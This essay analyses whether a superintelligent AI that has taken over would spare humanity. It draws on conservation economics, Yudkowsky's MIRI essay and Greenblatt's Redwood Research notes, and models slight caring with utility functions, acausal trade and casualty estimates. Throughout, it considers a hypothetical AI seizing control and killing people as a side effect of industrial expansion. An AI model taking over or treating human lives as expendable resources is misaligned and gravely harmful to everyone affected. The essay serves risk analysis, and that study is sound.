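Conservation mostly restricts people who want to use a particular piece of land or water. *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity* estimates that protecting the world's threatened birds, mammals and amphibians would mean giving up farming worth about $42.5 billion a year. Governments can't avoid this cost by protecting whatever land is cheapest, because the threatened species mostly live elsewhere. But they can often protect many more species for little extra money if they choose sites well.

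A frog may lose its valley to a farm, even though farming in general could easily spare one valley, because the farmer's whole income may depend on that land. An average over the world economy doesn't show this because it also counts businesses like a factory on another continent, which is unaffected by whether the frog survives.

The loss from delaying an AI's expansion would be spread much more evenly, so no single project would bear most of it. Every ship would leave and arrive a month later, and a few galaxies at the far edge would become unreachable. The AI couldn't avoid this loss by sparing some other planet instead.

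In the first months after a takeover, the AI's factories, power stations and mines would all be on Earth, so anything it left to humans would slow its growth. Once it had enough machines elsewhere to carry on without the Earth, leaving humans alone would hardly delay it. Sparing humans would therefore delay the AI most at the beginning, and they would have to survive that period to benefit from the smaller delay later.

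## Whether a superintelligence would pay a very small cost

In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky answers people who think a superintelligence will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's output to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault would never notice the loss of $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks. He could spend it on one expensive cookie if he wanted to, and so could someone far poorer. Yudkowsky concludes that what matters is whether Arnault wants to spend the money, and that the size of his fortune hardly matters. Random generosity wouldn't protect the Earth either. If Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more things than that to spend it on.

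Some readers of the MIRI essay objected to Yudkowsky's use of Arnault as an example. One commented that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another put his gifts at about $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in the essay. An earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates and included the reply that Gates gives money away, but for his own purposes and not to whoever asks.

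Another reader objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, not to receive a gift. Most people think taking $77 from someone is worse than refusing to give them $77. An AI might not make that distinction, and could simply choose whichever plan left it with slightly more.

Yudkowsky says he meant the example to show only that an agent won't give up even a tiny part of its wealth for something it has no interest in. The example doesn't show what an AI would do if it had a slight interest in keeping humans alive.

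### Two ways of caring slightly

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more an agent prefers it. Suppose an AI with resources R gets utility ln R from them, plus a small bonus ε if humans live. Sparing humans takes a fraction c of its resources. The AI then compares ln(R(1 − c)) + ε with ln R, and it spares humans if

ε > −ln(1 − c) ≈ c.

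This AI values resources as a share of its total, R, so R drops out of the condition and the AI makes the same choice whether it owns one planet or a billion galaxies. If it would give up a share of up to ε = 10^-6 to preserve humans, and doing so takes a share of c = 10^-9, it would be willing to give up a thousand times what is needed.

Now suppose that its utility is R plus a fixed value v if humans live. It cares by amount, and it spares humans only if

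v > cR.

If R is a billion galaxies and c is again 10^-9, then sparing humans takes cR, which is a whole galaxy. The AI would spare them only if it valued human survival more than anything else it could do with that galaxy, and few people would call that caring slightly. If it valued humans only as much as one star, it would spare them only if R were less than a billion stars, which is a hundredth of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars.

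Even an AI with a fairly strong concern for humans might not delay its expansion for long to spare them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes at Redwood Research imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The commenter thought such an AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone. But on Ord's figures, a month's delay loses at least 12 billion stars, so this AI would wait less than half an hour.

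An agent that weighs costs as a share of its wealth will pay more for the same thing when it is richer. If Arnault had logarithmic utility and an ε of one billionth for a stranger's happiness, he would pay the $77, because it is about half a billionth of his fortune. Someone with a million dollars and the same ε would pay at most a tenth of a cent.

An AI could also combine the two kinds of utility. If its utility from resources is ln R + bR, where b is a small positive number, it spares humans when ε is greater than about c(1 + bR). However small b is, the bR term dominates once R is large enough, and the AI then behaves as if it cared by amount. So caring by share is fragile if the AI adds its preferences together, because one preference that grows in proportion to resources can outweigh the rest.

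Yudkowsky thinks training would probably give an AI a messy utility function with perhaps a hundred pieces, at least one of which could always be satisfied slightly better with more energy. That would be enough to make the AI want to enclose the Sun. But a utility function that is logarithmic in energy also rises with every extra unit, so wanting more energy doesn't by itself mean the AI would refuse to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. For it to refuse, the value it places on each extra unit must not fall as it gains more energy.

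### Peaches and apples

Greenblatt argued about this with a commenter when he published his notes in September 2025. The commenter objected that he had assumed, without justification, that an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a small percentage of its resources on them. In the commenter's example, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1 per cent of the time. Even if he likes some variety, he may be satisfied with his five favourite fruits and never buy apples, his tenth favourite. The commenter thought that small motives don't suffice by default, and that an AI would need some extra mechanism for them to affect what it does.

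Greenblatt replied in the discussion of the Redwood Research notes that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. By slight caring, he means being willing to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources on something. He would say the shopper has a slight preference, and he agrees that the value of a galaxy could outweigh a slight preference for saving the Earth. He also agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans just because they were using the matter first. But people often care about more than the final arrangement. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their belongings when leaving them alone would take so few resources.

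This reply makes his argument consistent, but the conclusion now follows from the definition of slight caring. If an AI cares slightly only when it is willing to give up a billionth of its resources, then an AI that cares slightly will give them up, and the remaining question is how likely an AI is to care in that sense. The commenter thought this way of caring fitted humans, and minds made of many bargaining parts, but not AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

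Another participant called it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be as insensitive to scale as humans are, because the same insensitivity would badly damage its other abilities. That seems too strong, since an agent with logarithmic utility gets less from its second galaxy than from its first, but is still consistent and can plan, invest and build as well as any other. Greenblatt answered more modestly that an AI's preferences might not be linear and might be very inhuman, and that he didn't think the opposite was obvious.

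The first commenter also gave a reason not to rely on what an AI says about its own preferences. Suppose a language model is more likely to choose an action the more it prefers the result, and when asked, it chooses to preserve the Earth one time in ten. If preserving the Earth takes five steps and the model chooses again at each one with the same odds, it has a one in 100,000 chance of completing the plan. A mild preference that appears in conversation might therefore have almost no effect on a long project.

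A third participant allowed each person 100 times their body weight, or about eight tonnes of matter, for a minimally comfortable life. The participant then assumed a density of computation that seemed a plausible lower bound on what an AI could achieve. At that density, eight tonnes of matter could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could in three billion years. The participant therefore thought it hopeless to expect any flesh-and-blood humans to survive a takeover. Yet eight tonnes for each of eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. Both figures are right, and which one matters depends on whether the AI cares about the absolute amount of resources people use or their share of the total.

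### Which kind of caring conservation reveals

We could use conservation to distinguish the two kinds of caring if the price of keeping a species rose in proportion to the keeper's wealth. The AI's loss does scale this way, because a delay loses it a fixed fraction of whatever it could reach, but people rarely face such a price. Managing the habitat of one of Conde's single-site species costs about $1.5 million a year, and that doesn't automatically go up tenfold when the world economy does. As people get richer, they can spare that sum more easily, so we can't infer from their willingness to pay it whether they would keep paying if the price rose in proportion to their wealth.

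The price did rise in a few cases. New York has kept Central Park even as the surrounding land became some of the most expensive in the world, though New Yorkers keep the park mainly for their own enjoyment. American farmers ploughed up nearly all of the tallgrass prairie because its soil was so good for crops.

Extra money matters less to people as they get richer. A second house is usually worth less to its owner than the first, which leaves some money for protecting condors. But people have experienced this only over a limited range of wealth. Arnault's fortune is about 170 million (roughly 10^8) times as large as $1,000, whereas the combined output of 10^21 stars like the Sun would be more than 10^34 times humanity's present power use. No one has ever had a budget large enough to test whether their concern for frogs would survive an increase like that.

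Greenblatt's example of refusing to kill everyone for a galaxy doesn't show that a weak preference for other people's survival would be enough to protect them. People refuse because they have a strong rule against murder, and they have never faced the choice in practice. Yudkowsky makes a related point in the MIRI essay about people who seem to have no ambition to rule the universe. They have never had the option, so we can't conclude much from their not taking it. The same is true of people who seem too kind to take it.

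The record therefore supports only the claim that humans judge a sacrifice by the share of their wealth it takes, and only over the range of wealth that people have had. This makes it much less reassuring that a superintelligence would have to give up only a tiny share of its resources to spare us. The tiny share would be a disadvantage to us only if there were some positive reason to think that an AI's preferences would be linear in resources, and the arguments for that are suggestive at best.

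### How a small motive could still fail

Greenblatt lists several ways in which an AI that cares by share might still let humans die. One is impatience. With an ε of 10^-6, the AI would refuse to wait a month if the delay reduced the value of its plans by more than a millionth, and a discount rate of about 0.0012 per cent a year is enough to cause that loss. People discount the future far more steeply. An AI that had acquired a humanlike fondness for humans from its training might also have acquired humanlike impatience, which would easily outweigh the fondness.

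Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. If a takeover takes years, an impatient AI gains less from it and has more reason to accept a deal from humans now. So impatience is probably rarer among AIs that have taken over than among AIs in general.

Several AIs might also race each other and fail to coordinate. Greenblatt thinks this would kill people only if sparing them took a substantial part of a single competitor's resources, which could well be true in the first months.

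Finally, the AI might want humans to live but never get around to arranging it. Greenblatt calls this plausible but unlikely. People have left cheap rescues of species unfunded, which is direct evidence for this kind of failure, but it adds only a little to the risk because a superintelligence wouldn't have our divided budgets.

A commenter on the MIRI essay suggested another way a small motive could fail. An AI might be willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival at today's prices, but in an economy that is taking the Earth apart, oxygen, food and a safe place to live are complicated manufactured goods. Their price could rise above a dollar just when the person needs them. This argument works best if the AI is willing to spend a fixed amount. If it is willing to spend a fixed share of its wealth, the amount would grow, because the same industry that makes air scarce also makes the AI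 much richer.

How many species the AI cares about also matters. If it cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about people, it couldn't just put everyone in shelters and boil the oceans. Protecting all those animals in their habitats would take far more time and material, so a motive strong enough to save humans alone might be too weak to save the other species too. Greenblatt accepted this point but thinks an AI is more likely to care specially about humans.

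### Payment from outsiders

An AI that doesn't care about humans might still spare them because someone else would offer it something in return. When a commenter asked Greenblatt how his optimistic estimate divided between this kind of trade and kindness, he guessed 60 per cent for trade and 40 per cent for the AI's own preferences.

The simplest trade argument for preserving humans is that an AI spreading through space might meet an alien civilisation that cares about beings like us and would give something to have us back. One reader compared this to inheriting a work of art that you don't like. Storing it might take up a dollar's worth of space a year, and a collector may later want it very much. Other versions of the argument rely on acausal trade, in which two agents that can't communicate each do what the other would want, because each expects the other to reason the same way. The other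 party might be a distant civilisation or, on some interpretations of physics, a branch of our own history in which humans kept control of AI.

However, an outside buyer would help only if it wanted an outcome that is good for humans, and several participants in the Redwood Research discussion doubted that many would. They suggested that aliens might prefer a frozen copy of humanity to a living one, or a comfortable zoo designed to suit the aliens, and that the AI would want to keep whatever it could sell to the most buyers. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that humans considered about as bad as death. He also admitted that the two parts of his estimate are linked. If he came to think that humans, after reflection, wouldn't pay to rescue other humans, he would expect less from both aliens and AIs.

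Conservation provides almost no evidence about payments of this kind. Outsiders sometimes offer to take an unwanted animal, as wildlife parks did for Marius the giraffe, but one refusal by a zoo in Copenhagen is very weak evidence about interstellar trade.

### How Greenblatt's numbers combine

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI has at least a small motive, from either source, to keep humans alive. If it does, he thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that the motive wouldn't be enough, for the reasons above. He therefore estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that an AI has such a motive and that it is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

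He then makes some small corrections. He gives perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping humans alive, which would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 per cent to about 15. The AI also might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

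He adds an 8 per cent chance of many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of extinction because the AI might actively want to kill or drastically alter people. He adds a further 5 per cent chance of extinction from fighting during the takeover. Altogether he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds about 26 per cent of the population to the average. His expected death toll, given a takeover, is therefore about half of everyone alive.

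He later became somewhat more pessimistic. He now gives about a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on humans. He gives about a 75 per cent chance that trade would motivate it to do so, provided the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. His estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people rose to about 35 per cent.

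The conservation precedent informs only some of these inputs.

| Input, given a takeover | Greenblatt's guess | What conservation adds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI itself cares enough | 35% (revised) | One example of an intelligent species that cares about weaker ones |
| Outsiders would pay it enough | 75%, on the conditions above | Almost nothing |
| A small motive exists but doesn't suffice | 20%, or 15% after correction | Many cheap rescues that nobody paid for |
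| The AI wants to kill or alter people | 8% many deaths, 4% extinction | Some cases, such as the screwworm fly |
| Deaths in the takeover itself | 25% of people on average, 5% extinction | Very little |

An estimate based on conservation alone leaves out payments from outsiders, whom nobody has met. The chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient is then 0.35 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. In about seven takeovers out of ten, industry would kill most people unless the AI chose not to expand quickly or cared strongly about them. This result differs greatly from Greenblatt's own total, mostly because it excludes the payments from outsiders.

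### Lower and higher estimates

Soares replied to the notes on Twitter. He agrees with Greenblatt that after a takeover humans would be at best something like zoo animals, but disagrees about how many would get even that. He expects any weak preferences an AI has about humans to be distorted, so something other than existing people would probably satisfy them best. He also doubts that AIs would sell backups of humans to aliens, and says most ways of doing so would begin with something most people would call death.

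The reader with the points for stars puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, counting trade. About one percentage point of that is for preferences acquired in training. The reader argues that if developers could instil a regard for humans that holds up in a superintelligence, their alignment work would have gone well enough to prevent a takeover. An AI that has taken over is therefore likely to be less kind than one picked at random. This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but one per cent seems too low. Training could easily produce an AI that cares about humans a little and about something else much more, and such an AI might still take over.

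A commenter asked whether alignment should then be fairly easy, since developers would only have to strengthen an existing preference. That might be easier than starting from nothing, but strengthening a weak preference until it outranks all the others, without distorting it, could still be very hard.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) has the highest estimate of deaths among those that give detailed reasons. Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence leads to extinction or leaves a tiny remnant of humans in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Given a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. That figure follows if the first two outcomes count as takeovers and the second kills half of everyone on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is about 0.89.

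Levin thinks outcomes between few deaths and extinction are unlikely because people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, humans would resist desperately, and they would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. The comparison is loose because a crash subjects all passengers to much the same forces, whereas an AI could choose whom to kill.

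He also doubts that a rogue AI would reason as calmly as the one Greenblatt describes. He says that when current AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself, so it would not matter how little it would lose by sparing humans.

Levin and Greenblatt disagree most sharply over how wide the range of slight caring is. Levin thinks an AI would need a "Goldilocks-level" preference to let billions die as a side effect and still keep the rest alive. Greenblatt's original figures imply a 55 per cent chance that the AI has some motive but wouldn't spend as much as a thousandth of its resources on humans. The range from a ten-billionth to a thousandth spans seven powers of ten, so it is wide in proportional terms but very narrow in absolute terms. Nobody has a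 principled way to choose between these measures for a mind that doesn't exist yet.

*What mildest scenario do you consider doom?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, sometimes presents a more hopeful view than the people it cites hold. For example, it attributes to Christiano the view that most humans would survive a takeover because AIs would have a minute amount of kindness, but he thinks a takeover is about as likely as not to kill billions. The discussion also mentions that humans show this kind of kindness to other species, although they drove their own close competitors to extinction.

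The estimates also measure different outcomes. Levin puts a few humans surviving in a zoo in the same category as extinction, while Greenblatt counts extinction only if literally everyone dies. The condor programme is considered a success although it began with only 27 birds. If a superintelligence kept only 27 humans, Levin would count that among his worst outcomes, and nearly all of the other eight billion people would agree.
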